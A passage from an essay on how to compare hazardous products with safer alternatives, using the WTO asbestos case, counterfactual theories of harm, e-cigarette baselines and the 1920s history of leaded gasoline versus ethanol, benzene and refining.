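France banned asbestos from the start of 1997. Canada, which exported chrysotile asbestos, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under WTO rules, a country may restrict trade when "necessary" to protect human life or health. A restriction is not necessary if the country could reasonably have protected people just as well with a measure that restricts trade less.

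In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body had to compare asbestos with the fibers that could replace it, such as cellulose and glass fibers. Canada argued that these substitutes might also be harmful. The Appellate Body replied that a country may stop the spread of a highly dangerous product while allowing a less dangerous one in its place.

The Appellate Body also had to compare the ban with a weaker measure that Canada proposed, "controlled use", in which people would handle asbestos under strict safety rules. It rejected this alternative because France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and a country may decide for itself how much protection it wants. The evidence left serious doubt that controlled use would protect builders and people who repair their own homes, and leaving some of them exposed would not have achieved France's goal.

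The French ban let a business temporarily keep using chrysotile if no substitute was both less risky for workers and technically safe for the job. The business had to justify its continued use to the authorities every year.

A country defending a ban must show that it is necessary. In a 2005 case about American restrictions on online gambling, the Appellate Body clarified that the complaining country must name an alternative, and the defending country must then show why it is inadequate. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical or would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

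| Rule | Who must prove what | How good the alternative must be | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US design defect (most states) | The victim shows that an alternative existed | Practical and safer overall | Weighed against the injuries avoided |
| REACH, Article 60(4) | The company shows that none exists | Less risky overall and technically feasible | Must be economically feasible |
| Essential use | The company shows that society needs the use and that none exists | Safer, with acceptable performance | No set limit |
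| WTO health exception | The complaining country names one and the defending country shows it is inadequate | Must give the protection the country chose | Must not be prohibitive |

Under these rules, when nobody knows whether a good alternative exists, an American victim loses the case, while a company applying under REACH should be refused. The rules also give makers different incentives to look for alternatives. Where the victim has to prove that a safer design existed, a maker who studies one may create evidence for a future lawsuit, whereas a company that has to prove none exists must do the study to get approval. But no company can test every substitute, so a regulator who demanded complete proof would refuse every application. The law needs to limit which alternatives count, whoever has the burden of proof.

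### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

The economist Harold Demsetz gave the best-known reason for such a limit in *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued in 1962 that a free market would invest too little in invention, partly because inventors cannot capture all the value of what they discover. Demsetz replied that Arrow had compared the market with an ideal, which did not prove that the government, with its own faults, would do better. He called this the "nirvana" approach and proposed comparing real institutions with each other.

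Defenders of hazardous products can similarly object that a substitute that exists only in a laboratory will look better than it is, because it has no record of accidents, shortages or complaints, while the existing product's faults are well known after years of sales. Hornbeck, for example, later estimated that Fogel's imaginary canals would have replaced much less of what the railroads did than Fogel believed.

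Demsetz also criticized people who ignore the cost of switching from one arrangement to another. A refinery or factory built for one chemical may need years of work before it can use another. Critics who ignore this cost credit the alternative with benefits that nobody could have had at the time.

Demsetz's objection is a good reason to reject imaginary alternatives, but not to compare a product with nothing. He wanted people to choose between the real options, as Fischhoff and his colleagues also recommended. A maker who ignores a real substitute that is on sale is also avoiding that choice.

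Defenders of a hazardous product can also idealize it. Canada's "controlled use" approach to asbestos assumed that every builder would follow every safety rule. A maker who assumes customers will always read the label, or who rejects a substitute because it is slightly worse in one respect, holds the substitute to a standard the product doesn't meet. A fair comparison judges both products as people would actually use them.

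### A test of feasibility

Critics can answer Demsetz by showing that the alternative was feasible when the maker decided. They need evidence about its performance, cost, supply and known hazards. The invented example shows how these factors affect the result. The alternative starts with a benefit of 92 and a harm of 5, so its net value is 87, compared with 70 for the product.

*Performance* means how well the alternative serves users' purpose under ordinary conditions. The alternative doesn't need to match the product in every respect, as long as any shortfall counts against it. If the alternative's benefit is 92 in trials but only 88 in everyday use, its net value falls to 83.

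*Cost* includes new equipment, training and lost time as well as the price. If these come to 6 units for each user, the alternative's net value falls to 77, which is still higher than the product's. The extra cost would be a sufficient reason to reject the alternative only if it exceeded 13 units.

*Supply* means how many users can get the alternative, and when. Manufacturers might be able to supply only 60 percent of users in the first year, for example. In 2025, a California court had to decide whether an unleaded aviation fuel was commercially available.

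| Policy in the first year | Average net value per user |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the product | 70 |
| Ban the product at once, leaving 40 percent with nothing | 46.2 |
| 60 percent switch and 40 percent keep the product | 74.2 |

An immediate ban would make people worse off on average, even though the alternative is better. But the shortage does not justify selling the product to everyone. The best policy is to let only those who cannot yet get the alternative keep using the product. The exceptions in France's asbestos ban and the switching plans under REACH are based on the same reasoning. A shortage also supports the maker's case less if the maker caused it, for instance by refusing to license or produce the alternative.

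*Known hazards* have to include all the harms researchers have found in the alternative, to bystanders as well as users, not only the harm that made people want to replace the product. After the adjustments for performance and cost, the alternative leads by 7 units, so its harm could rise from 5 to almost 12 before it lost its advantage. Critics need enough testing to show that an extra harm of 7 or more is unlikely, but they don't have to prove that the alternative is harmless. Even this can be hard when the substitute is new. Carlos de Prada, who directs a Spanish campaign against toxic chemicals, told El Español that when regulators restrict one substance, a chemically similar and less studied one may replace it, a problem known as regrettable substitution.

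A maker may ask for more time to study the substitute. Hansson calls one version of this argument the "delay fallacy". People can nearly always learn something from more research, so if that were reason enough to wait, nobody would ever have to act. Meanwhile, the existing product keeps causing harm. In the invented example, every user who could have switched loses 7 units for each year of delay, and the research is worth that loss only if it has a realistic chance of changing the decision.

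## The case for measuring against what would have happened anyway

A third view is that a product's effect is the difference it makes to what actually happens, and that q, the share of users who would have switched to an alternative, is a fact to estimate.

On this view, a maker gets no credit for benefits that people would have had anyway, and no blame for the absence of a substitute that nobody would have used. A regulator also needs this comparison to know whether a ban will help people, because the ban's effect depends on how people would actually respond, even if they should respond differently.

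### The counterfactual account of harm

Philosophers call this idea the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm. As Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines it, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The "closest possible world" is roughly how things would have gone if the event had not happened and as little else as possible had changed. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, give a version that covers benefit as well as harm, and the size of each. If W_1 is how well off a person is after the event, and W_0 is how well off she would have been without it, then

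effect = W_1 − W_0

A positive effect is a benefit and a negative one is a harm. The word "overall" allows for mixed cases. A drug that cures an infection but causes a week of nausea harms the patient in one respect and benefits her overall.

The account explains why even a death without suffering harms someone whose remaining years would have been happy, since it deprives her of them, and why death doesn't harm someone whose remaining years would have been miserable. These judgments are difficult to explain with rival theories. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh opposes accounts of this kind, but calls them dominant in the LSE abstract *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026).

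One problem with this comparison is that there may be no single fact about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard way of understanding counterfactuals leaves it indeterminate whether any event is terribly harmful, highly beneficial or somewhere in between. The comparison avoids this problem only if it can ignore freakish outcomes. Product analysts ignore them in practice, because they estimate what share of users would probably have switched rather than what would have happened to each user.

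### The baseline in US regulation

American federal agencies use a similar baseline to estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation, following Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, describes this baseline as the likely state of the world without federal intervention, now and in the future. Suppose factories are already replacing a toxic solvent and would finish in five years. A ban today would prevent only the illnesses that the solvent would have caused during those five years.

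The version of Circular A-4 now in force dates from 2003. Hay and Xie (2023) report in *Circular A-4* that OMB proposed a revision in April 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. The circular may now have less influence. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the Trump administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules that no statute requires, regardless of the rules' benefits and costs.

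Agencies have often handled the baseline badly. The Mercatus Center graded 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on this point, and they averaged 2.4 out of 5. In 4 of the rules, the agency gave no clear baseline, and in another 15 it asserted one without analysis or evidence.

The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on American rules for assessing pollution damage, defines the baseline as the condition a natural resource would be in today if the pollution had not reached it. A common mistake is to use the conditions before the event instead. If disease was already killing a bay's oysters when a tanker spilled oil there, the polluter is responsible only for the difference between the number of oysters that remain and the number that would have survived the disease.

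### E-cigarettes and their several baselines

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapor that the user inhales. Without them, some users would have kept smoking, some would have tried to quit with nicotine patches, and some would have used nothing, so the benefit of e-cigarettes has to be measured against a different baseline for each group.

Good trial evidence exists for people who already smoke. In August 2026, Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, updated its review of 80 studies involving 29,861 adult smokers. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* gives these results:

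| Method | Smokers per 100 who quit for at least six months |
|---|---|
| Nicotine e-cigarettes | 8 to 10 |
| Nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum | 6 |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 6 |
| Counseling alone, or no help | 5 |

Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine replacement. It is less certain that they work better than counseling or no help, because the smokers in those trials knew which treatment they got. Serious unwanted effects were rare, but longer trials are needed to assess safety fully.

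Measuring against patches instead of no help makes little difference here, because patches and gum produce only about one extra quitter per 100. In *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, an earlier edition of the review, Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025) suggest that patches and gum have this small effect because they supply nicotine more slowly than cigarettes and don't replace the habit of holding a cigarette and taking a puff.

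Even so, the trials don't show that e-cigarettes are more effective than the best safer alternative. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026), the pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh pointed out that the trials used nicotine replacement in varied ways. The review does not establish that vaping is better than a well-planned combination of a patch, a faster-acting product and counseling.

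Nicola Lindson, who led the review, told the journal that for people who still smoke, smoking is "the most important comparison to make". The trials don't cover teenage users who have never smoked. They have no smoking habit to break, so the quit rates don't measure any benefit to them.

An invented example shows how the groups affect the total. Suppose smoking does 20 units of harm to a person, vaping does 2, and patches do none. Suppose also that e-cigarettes help 10 in 100 smokers quit, the top of Cochrane's range, and that these 10 keep vaping while the other 90 go back to smoking and stop vaping.

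| Group of 100 people | Harm without e-cigarettes | Harm with e-cigarettes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who would have had no help | 1,900 | 1,820 | −80 |
| Smokers who would have used patches | 1,880 | 1,820 | −60 |
| Teenagers who would have used nothing | 0 | 200 | +200 |

Smokers who quit benefit greatly, but most attempts fail, so the average gain per attempt is small. In this example, 250 smokers who would otherwise have had no help would need to try e-cigarettes to offset the harm to 100 teenagers. If vaping does only 1 unit of harm, about 111 smokers are enough.

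The result also depends on how many of the teenagers would have smoked if e-cigarettes had not existed. If 10 of the 100 would have done so, the harm without e-cigarettes is 200, the same as the harm with them. In general, vaping lowers the total harm to such a group if the share who would otherwise have smoked is greater than

H_vaping / H_smoking

which is 2/20, or 10 percent, in the example. Surveys of people's past smoking cannot supply this share. According to *Vaping cessation interventions*, a 2026 review, more than 65 percent of American vapers aged 18 to 24 have never smoked, while more than 95 percent of those aged 65 and over smoke or used to. The young adults who never smoked may include some who would have started if they had not had e-cigarettes.

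Adding up benefits and harms across groups can hide an unfair result, since a smoker's better health doesn't help a teenager who becomes dependent on nicotine. Regulators can often treat the groups differently, such as by letting adult smokers buy e-cigarettes while restricting flavors and packaging that appeal to children.

### The replacement argument

A maker can use the same baseline to argue that it adds no harm, because someone else would have supplied the same product or a worse one. AI developers make this *replacement argument* about their rivals.

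Suppose a firm's sales cause D deaths. If the firm withdrew, rivals would replace a share r of those sales with a product that is k times as deadly. The firm's sales then add

D × (1 − r × k)

deaths. With D at 100 and an equally deadly rival product that replaces every sale, the firm adds none. If rivals would replace only 80 percent of the sales, it adds 20. If their product is also one and a half times as deadly, the result is −20, and the firm has saved 20 lives by staying in business.

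The argument therefore depends on evidence about r and k. A firm that says "someone else would have sold it" has usually just assumed that r is 1. Rivals may lack the factories or skill to replace the product, or may need time. If the product kills 100 people a year and a rival would have launched the same thing two years later, the firm is responsible for 200 additional deaths, even though the rival would eventually have replaced every sale.

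A maker who defends a harmful product by arguing that a rival would have sold it anyway must use the same baseline for the product's benefits. If a rival would have sold the same painkiller, patients would have had the same relief as well as the same heart attacks, so the firm did neither harm nor good.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover observed that most people are not inclined to take the argument "If I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But he noted that it is hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges decisions mainly or entirely by their consequences.

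Glover distinguished this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers are just as hungry, but each bandit claims to have harmed nobody because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. Glover replied with a "principle of divisibility", under which each act causes a hundredth of the harm if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm.

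The principle is a good reply to a firm that emits one percent of a harmful pollutant and says its share is too small to notice, but it doesn't refute the replacement argument. Each villager keeps a bean if one bandit stays home, whereas total sales don't fall if a firm withdraws and a rival takes over its customers.

Glover also thought refusing can have indirect effects, because people who act independently help create a climate in which others feel less pressure to conform. A firm that publicly refuses to sell a product may make it easier for its rivals, or their employees, to refuse, which would lower r. But a firm cannot assume this will happen, and the effect may be small.

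Another objection is that consequences are not all that matters. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes on the paper, points out that someone who cares about fairness thinks being unfair is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. If a group of firms agrees to stop selling a dangerous product, one that secretly continues takes advantage of the others, even if a firm outside the group would otherwise have sold to its customers. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) also raises the danger that people would rationalize terrible behavior by telling themselves it makes no difference.

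### When a second wrongdoer stands ready

Philosophers test the counterfactual account with *preemption* cases, in which one event causes a harm that another event would otherwise have caused. Suppose company A dumps solvent into a river and ten people downstream die of poisoning. Company B had a truck waiting at the same spot and would have dumped the same load if A had not. The ten would have died either way, so on the counterfactual account A did not harm them. B did not harm them either, because it never dumped anything, so the account implies that nobody harmed them.

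Some defenders of the account accept this conclusion and compare such cases to hurting someone because it is the only way to prevent another person from hurting him more. The comparison doesn't fit A, which could have kept its solvent out of the river and warned the police about B. Others revise the account. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, acknowledges that preemption has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the idea of harm, and defends a version of the account that he believes solves the problem. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* instead proposes prioritizing the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

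If both companies dump their loads at once, and either load is enough to kill all ten people, each can truthfully say that holding back its own load would have saved nobody. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act like this may still be wrong, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who would have spared the victims if they had all acted differently, and requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders.

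Parfit's point matters for industries because an analyst cannot find an industry's effect by adding up the effects of its members. If five firms each sell a fifth of a product that kills 1,000 people a year, and any four could immediately supply the fifth firm's customers, then no firm can save a life by withdrawing alone. The five individual effects add up to zero, yet if all five withdrew, 1,000 fewer people would die each year. A regulator with power over all five should therefore compare the present situation with one in which none of them sells the product.

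This point is weaker against company A when B is only ready to act, because B has done nothing that could combine with A's act to cause the deaths. It seems more natural to say that A's solvent killed ten people, whatever B would have done. But that means giving up the idea that an act must always make a difference to a harm in order to cause it.

### A firm's control over its own baseline

The philosopher Alastair Norcross described a case with only one wrongdoer, a basketball coach who loses his temper with a philosopher named Phil and chokes him. The coach has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have torn Phil apart. The counterfactual account implies that choking Phil did not harm him, since Phil would otherwise have suffered something worse. But if the coach could have walked away, the fact that he would otherwise have done something worse is a poor excuse,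 because he is partly responsible for his temper.

A firm is in a similar position when its own decisions determine which alternatives exist. Suppose it can afford to develop only one of the two products in the invented example, the hazardous one with a net value of 70 or the safer one with a net value of 87. It develops the hazardous product and patents the safer one so that nobody else can make it. Ten years later, an analyst asks what would happen if the firm stopped selling the hazardous product. No factory makes the safer one, so q is zero and the hazardous product adds 70 units per user. If the analyst instead compares the firm's two original options, the firm's choice left each user 17 units worse off.

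Both figures can be correct. The figure of 70 is a good reason not to withdraw the product before a substitute is ready. It does not justify the original decision, because that decision is the only reason q is zero. The same problem arises with General Motors' choice of lead over other ways of stopping engine knock.

If a firm could defend itself by pointing to its own fallback plan, it would benefit from having a worse plan. Suppose it can show that it would have sold its customers a product worth −20 if it hadn't sold them the one worth 70. Its measured contribution rises from 70 to 90, although nothing has changed for the customers. Rewarding the firm for this would encourage it to neglect safer designs, or at least to keep no evidence that it had considered them.

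Firms control their baselines to different degrees. A small manufacturer probably has to take its rivals' plans and its customers' tastes as given. A dominant firm may own the key patents, pay for most of the research and help write the technical standards, so it affects what its rivals will sell as well as what it sells. Judging either firm fairly means treating as fixed what it could not reasonably have changed and comparing its conduct with the options it had.

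### Difference and justification

The comparison with a better option is more plausible as a test of whether someone was justified in putting others at risk than as part of the definition of harm. If people harmed others whenever they could have done something better for them, almost anyone who kept their savings would be harming every stranger they could have greatly helped by giving the money away.

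Company A may have made no difference to the number of deaths, but it was not justified in dumping its solvent. Conversely, a drug company may be justified in selling a medicine that makes some patients much worse off. It may have tested the medicine thoroughly and sold it to patients who had no other treatment, then later discovered a fatal side effect that no reasonable trial could have detected.

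A standard example in ethics shows why the two judgments can differ. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as floodwater rises, and rescuers don't know which. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine men wherever they are. Either of the first two gates would save five men on average, so the rescuers should close the third, even though they know that one of the others would save all ten. Anyone who later learns where the miners were can say that this choice led to a man's death, but cannot fairly blame the rescuers for it.

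The two judgments also require different evidence. To estimate the difference a product made, researchers can use trials, sales figures and what customers did after a ban or a shortage. To judge the maker, they need to know which options its managers considered, what those options would have cost, and what the managers knew about the dangers when they chose.

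## Leaded gasoline and the other ways to stop engine knock

General Motors (GM) began selling tetraethyl lead in 1923. By then its engineers had tested, patented and recommended other ways to stop engine knock, but in 1925 they told the public that there were none. The case therefore lets us check what a maker knew about the alternatives to its product.

Most of the evidence about the 1920s comes from one historian, William Kovarik, who is also the leading advocate of the view that lead had workable alternatives. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) draws on about eighty boxes of papers that GM released in 1991, mostly from the office of Thomas Midgley, its chief fuel researcher. The papers are incomplete. No public archive has Midgley's laboratory notebooks or the thousands of documents his staff called the "Lead Diary".

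### Knock, compression and octane

In a gasoline engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and the spreading flame pushes the piston down. The flame also heats and squeezes the fuel it has not yet reached. If that fuel gets too hot, it explodes instead of burning smoothly. The driver hears a knock, and the engine loses power. Heavy knocking can damage the engine.

The *compression ratio*, r, is the volume of the cylinder when the piston is at the bottom divided by the volume when it is at the top. In an idealized engine, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work is

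1 − 1/r^0.4

This comes to 45 percent at a ratio of 4.5 and 54 percent at a ratio of 7, so the engine with the higher ratio gets about a fifth more work from each gallon. Real engines waste much more heat, but they also gain from higher compression. But compressing the mixture more makes it hotter and more likely to knock.

An antiknock agent is therefore valuable mainly because it lets engineers build a better engine. Midgley told people who wrote to him that in an ordinary low-compression engine his additives could only stop the knock. GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, had announced in February 1922 that an additive could double a car's mileage, and Midgley explained that the saving depended on doubling the compression. By the formula above, raising the compression ratio from 4.5 to 9 yields only about 29 percent more work, so most of the promised gain would have had to come from something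 else.

Engineers now measure resistance to knock by *octane number*. Iso-octane, which resists knock, counts as 100, and heptane, which knocks easily, counts as 0. A gasoline with an octane number of 70 knocks like a mixture of 70 percent iso-octane and 30 percent heptane. This scale did not exist when GM chose lead, so engineers used other tests, such as raising an engine's compression ratio until the fuel began to knock. Kovarik (2003), in *ETHYL*, reports that the British engineer Harry Ricardo found a limit of 7.5 for pure alcohol, compared with 4.5 to 6 for the gasolines then on sale.

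### The options of the 1920s

Charles Kettering, who ran research at GM, sorted antiknock agents by how much of them the fuel needed. "High percentage" agents, such as alcohol and benzene, make up between a tenth and a half of the fuel. They resist knock themselves, so adding them to gasoline makes the blend more resistant. "Low percentage" agents work in doses of a few grams per gallon by interfering with the reactions that cause knock. Tetraethyl lead, for example, does this through the fine particles of lead oxide it forms when it breaks down in the hot cylinder.

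*Ethanol* is the alcohol in drinks. According to Kovarik, adding a pint and a half of it to a gallon of gasoline, for a blend of 15 to 20 percent, reduces knock about as much as adding three grams of tetraethyl lead. The US Department of Agriculture and the Navy later compared a 20 percent blend with leaded gasoline and found them almost exactly equal in power and usable compression, but the government never published the 1933 report. Ethanol has less energy per gallon than gasoline, and engines are harder to start on it in the cold. If water gets into the tank, the ethanol can separate from the gasoline, though Midgley and others knew that a small amount of a third liquid, called a binder, would prevent this.

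Benzene, made from coal, was already sold in blends with gasoline. In January 1924, GM signed contracts with three oil companies to distribute its lead additive, Ethyl fluid. The contracts stated that three grams of the fluid per gallon would have the same antiknock effect as 40 percent benzene. GM could hardly have used benzene as its yardstick for lead if benzene did not work. But benzene is also poisonous. In 1922 Alice Hamilton, the Harvard physician who became lead's best-known critic, had published an article on benzene's growing menace to industrial workers.

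Iron carbonyl was the nearest rival to lead, because it also worked in small doses. Carl Bosch, a chemist at the German firm I.G. Farben, gave Kettering a sample in November 1924. Kettering excitedly telegraphed America that engines needed about two and a half times as much of it as of lead, but that the amount equivalent to a pound of lead would cost only 70 cents after freight and duty. Tetraethyl lead then cost $1.16 or $1.66 a pound, depending on the manufacturing process. Kettering added that iron carbonyl might be non-poisonous. In his own tests, however, it left deposits on the spark plugs and seemed to wear the engine. Farben replied that its tests showed no such wear, and it sold the additive in Germany and Italy from 1926. Kovarik thinks each side probably slanted the evidence, since GM was negotiating to buy and Farben to sell.

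*Better refining* could reduce knock without an additive. Refiners could choose crude oils that gave better gasoline, or use heat to crack large oil molecules into smaller ones. According to Kovarik, refinery improvements raised gasoline's octane rating by 20 to 30 points, while the usual three grams of lead added about 9. T.A. Boyd, a chemist who worked with Midgley, said in 1960 that refining had been the major factor in improving engines. Frank Howard, who had represented Standard Oil of New Jersey in the lead business, agreed.

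These figures undermine the claim that modern engines depended on lead, but they do not prove that refining made lead unnecessary in 1925. Catalytic cracking, an important improvement, arrived only in the mid-1930s, so some of the 20 to 30 points probably came after 1925. Refiners could also add lead to the better gasoline and get both gains.

| Option | Amount needed | Main difficulty in the mid-1920s |
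|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | 15 to 20 percent of the fuel | Supply, and separation if water got in |
| Benzene | 40 percent of the fuel | Supply, and its own toxicity |
| Iron carbonyl | About 2.5 times the weight of lead | Deposits and disputed engine wear |
| Better refining | No additive | New equipment and time to build it |
| Tetraethyl lead | About 3 grams per gallon | Toxicity, and damage to plugs and valves |

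### Midgley's earlier work and his claim in 1925

Midgley was looking for all of these at once. He had applied for a patent on a blend of alcohol and cracked gasoline in February 1920. In October 1921 he drove from Dayton to a meeting of automotive engineers in Indianapolis in a car that had a compression ratio of 7:1 and ran on gasoline with 30 percent alcohol. He told them that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages".

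Midgley's team discovered the effect of tetraethyl lead two months later, but he remained interested in the alternatives. In June 1922 he and Boyd told the same society that benzene was known to reduce knock and alcohol to improve combustion. They expected both to become more common as American oil ran out. In March 1923, when leaded gasoline was already on sale, Midgley privately advised Navy fliers not to use it on a Pacific flight. Lead was still causing trouble with spark plugs and valves, and he thought a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol would probably be best.

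In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became delirious and died of lead poisoning. By 1925, lead had killed at least 17 people in factories that made the additive. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline.

In April 1925 Midgley defended his discovery, tetraethyl lead, before the American Chemical Society. He said that as far as science knew, it was "the only material available" that could produce the results he had described. He argued that nobody could justify giving it up unless making it involved a "grave and inescapable hazard". His argument assumed that no acceptable substitute existed, but his own road test, patent application and advice to the Navy contradicted this.

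A more charitable reading is that he meant the only *low-percentage* agent ready for the market. GM's researchers had spoken this loosely before. In 1920 Kettering called aniline, a foul-smelling additive the company soon abandoned, the only known solution to knock, although he knew that alcohol and benzene worked. The results Midgley listed also included saving petroleum and making cars cheaper, which an expensive blend might not have done. But his audience could not have guessed these qualifications. Officials were deciding whether to allow a poison in the nation's fuel, and it mattered to them whether the alternative to lead was another additive or knocking engines.

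### The conference of May 1925

The US Public Health Service held a conference on leaded gasoline in Washington on May 20, 1925. More than a hundred people from industry, labor, government and universities attended.

Kettering, who spoke first, was more careful than Midgley had been. He said that GM could get high compression without knock with alcohols, benzene-like compounds and some kinds of gasoline, but not with the great volume of ordinary fuel. Kovarik treats this as a denial that viable alternatives existed, but it can also be read as an admission that they worked and a claim that they were in short supply. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, notes that nobody asked Kettering why the industry could not add these alternatives to ordinary gasoline.

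Other speakers for the industry described lead's benefits without comparing it with what else drivers could have used. Robert Kehoe was a medical consultant to the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had founded to sell the additive. He said that nobody should discard something so important on the basis of opinion. Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

Hamilton replied that she was "utterly unwilling to believe" that only tetraethyl lead could stop engine knock, and asked the chemists to find something else. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on car exhaust, also said there were other possibilities, but neither named a particular fuel. According to Boyd's unpublished memoir, Hamilton told Kettering during a break that thousands of things would be better than lead, he offered her twice her salary to name one, and she said she wouldn't work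 for him.

Kettering ran the laboratory that had tested the alternatives, but his offer put the burden of identifying a substitute on Hamilton, a physician, who was less able to do it. EU chemicals law now puts that burden on the party better able to identify one.

Hamilton had little chance to get help from others at the conference. The *New York World* reported two days later that the organizers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have additives as effective as lead but without its danger. At the last minute, the conference decided that this was outside its scope, since it had met to consider the danger of lead and not the safety of anything else. It closed after one day, although the Surgeon General had said in his opening statement that it would last several. Delegates who wanted to discuss other additives did so informally. Five days before the conference, the Commerce Department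 had printed a report on alcohol fuel abroad, but newspapers did not mention it. Kovarik says that about two dozen industrial countries routinely used alcohol fuel at the time.

The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of medical experts, which kept to the same narrow question. Its researchers found damaged red blood cells in 46 percent of garage workers who handled leaded gasoline and 24 percent of those who did not, but no symptoms of lead poisoning in either group. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline. It warned that wider use might be more dangerous and asked for the research to continue.

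One member, C.E.A. Winslow of Yale, wanted the report to recommend an intensive search for antiknock agents with less poisonous metals, or none. The final report left this out. Winslow had been writing to the Ford Motor Company, which told him that a German firm was making synthetic alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. The German supply was only 60,000 gallons a month, but he was asking only for the search to continue.

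Even an uncertain risk may be reason enough to act when a good substitute exists, as it did for the pregnancy-test pills that Norway withdrew. The committee did not compare leaded gasoline with benzene or alcohol blends, so it looked for proof of harm from lead alone and did not find enough. A comparison would not have allowed the Public Health Service to ban the additive, because the Service had no legal power to do so.

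### The best case for lead

Lead worked in very small doses, which was a real advantage. One liter of the additive treated about 300 gallons of gasoline. Getting the same effect in 300 gallons of fuel would have taken about 60 gallons of alcohol (20 percent of the blend) or 120 gallons of benzene (40 percent). Oil companies would have had to buy, ship and store all of it, whereas with lead they could keep selling almost pure gasoline.

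Lead was also cheap. In the mid-1920s, three grams of it cost about a cent or slightly less. By 1937 the price had fallen to 26 cents a pound, or less than a fifth of a cent for three grams. An alcohol blend could also cost little extra if the alcohol was cheap, since each gallon of alcohol replaced a gallon of gasoline. But in 1921 Midgley put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at $2 a gallon, so the alcohol in one gallon of a 20 percent blend would have cost 40 cents.

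In 1921, American distillers made only about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol, while the country used billions of gallons of gasoline. Boyd had spent part of the summer of 1920 at Yale learning how to make alcohol from wood and other plant fiber. The cheapest process yielded 20 gallons per ton of wood, and he thought a profitable one would need to yield at least 50. For the time being, fuel alcohol would have to come mostly from food crops.

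Prohibition, which began in 1920, added to the obstacles to using alcohol as fuel. Industrial alcohol remained legal, but the manager of GM's laboratory wrote in September 1921 that he had "finally managed" to get some pure grain alcohol, and he devoted most of a long memo to the rules for guarding it. A national network of fuel-alcohol depots would have tempted bootleggers. Kovarik answers that Prohibition also left distilleries with alcohol they could not sell as drink, and that farmers with surplus grain would have welcomed the business.

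GM's engineers had another argument for lead, which they did not make at the conference. Geologists then expected American oil to run out within a few decades, and Kettering wanted cars to be ready to run on alcohol when it did. Alcohol works best in high-compression engines, and lead would let GM start building them at once. In a confidential history prepared in 1936, DuPont, which owned a large share of GM, called this "an important special motive" for the research. Under this plan, lead would be used only until alcohol was plentiful.

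Even so, a fair comparison would take into account the improvements that engineers could reasonably expect to make to both leaded gasoline and alcohol blends. In 1922 and 1923, lead particles from the fuel burned holes in exhaust systems and valve seats, and lead oxide coated spark plugs until engines stopped. Midgley expected to solve these problems with harder alloys and other chemicals, and he largely did. Alcohol's problems with water and cold starting also had known remedies.

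### Replacing all gasoline and blending a fifth

Most of the discouraging estimates of alcohol supply were of little use in judging alcohol as an antiknock agent, because they were based on replacing gasoline altogether.

| Estimate | Purpose of the alcohol | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1919 | Replace all gasoline | 50 to 60 percent of grain and sugar crops |
| Boyd | Replace all gasoline | 46 percent of all foodstuffs |
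| Kettering, about 1921 | Replace all gasoline | Over half of all farmland |
| Ormandy, a British researcher, 1919 | Blended fuel | 5 percent of the grain crop |
| Kovarik, using Boyd's figure | 20 percent blend | About 9 percent of grain and sugar crops |

Kettering and his staff had reason to ask about replacing gasoline entirely with alcohol, because they worried that oil would run out. But stopping knock would take at most a fifth as much alcohol.

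Kovarik's 9 percent is slightly too high because it is just a fifth of Boyd's 46 percent. Boyd calculated how much alcohol would supply the same energy as the country's gasoline. Kettering and Midgley's wartime research had found that an airplane might need about a third more fuel if it ran on alcohol. At that rate, replacing 100 gallons of gasoline takes about 133 gallons of alcohol. With a 20 percent blend, a driver would need about 105 gallons for the same energy, of which 21 would be alcohol. That is 16 percent of 133 gallons, and 16 percent of Boyd's 46 percent is about 7 percent of the crops.

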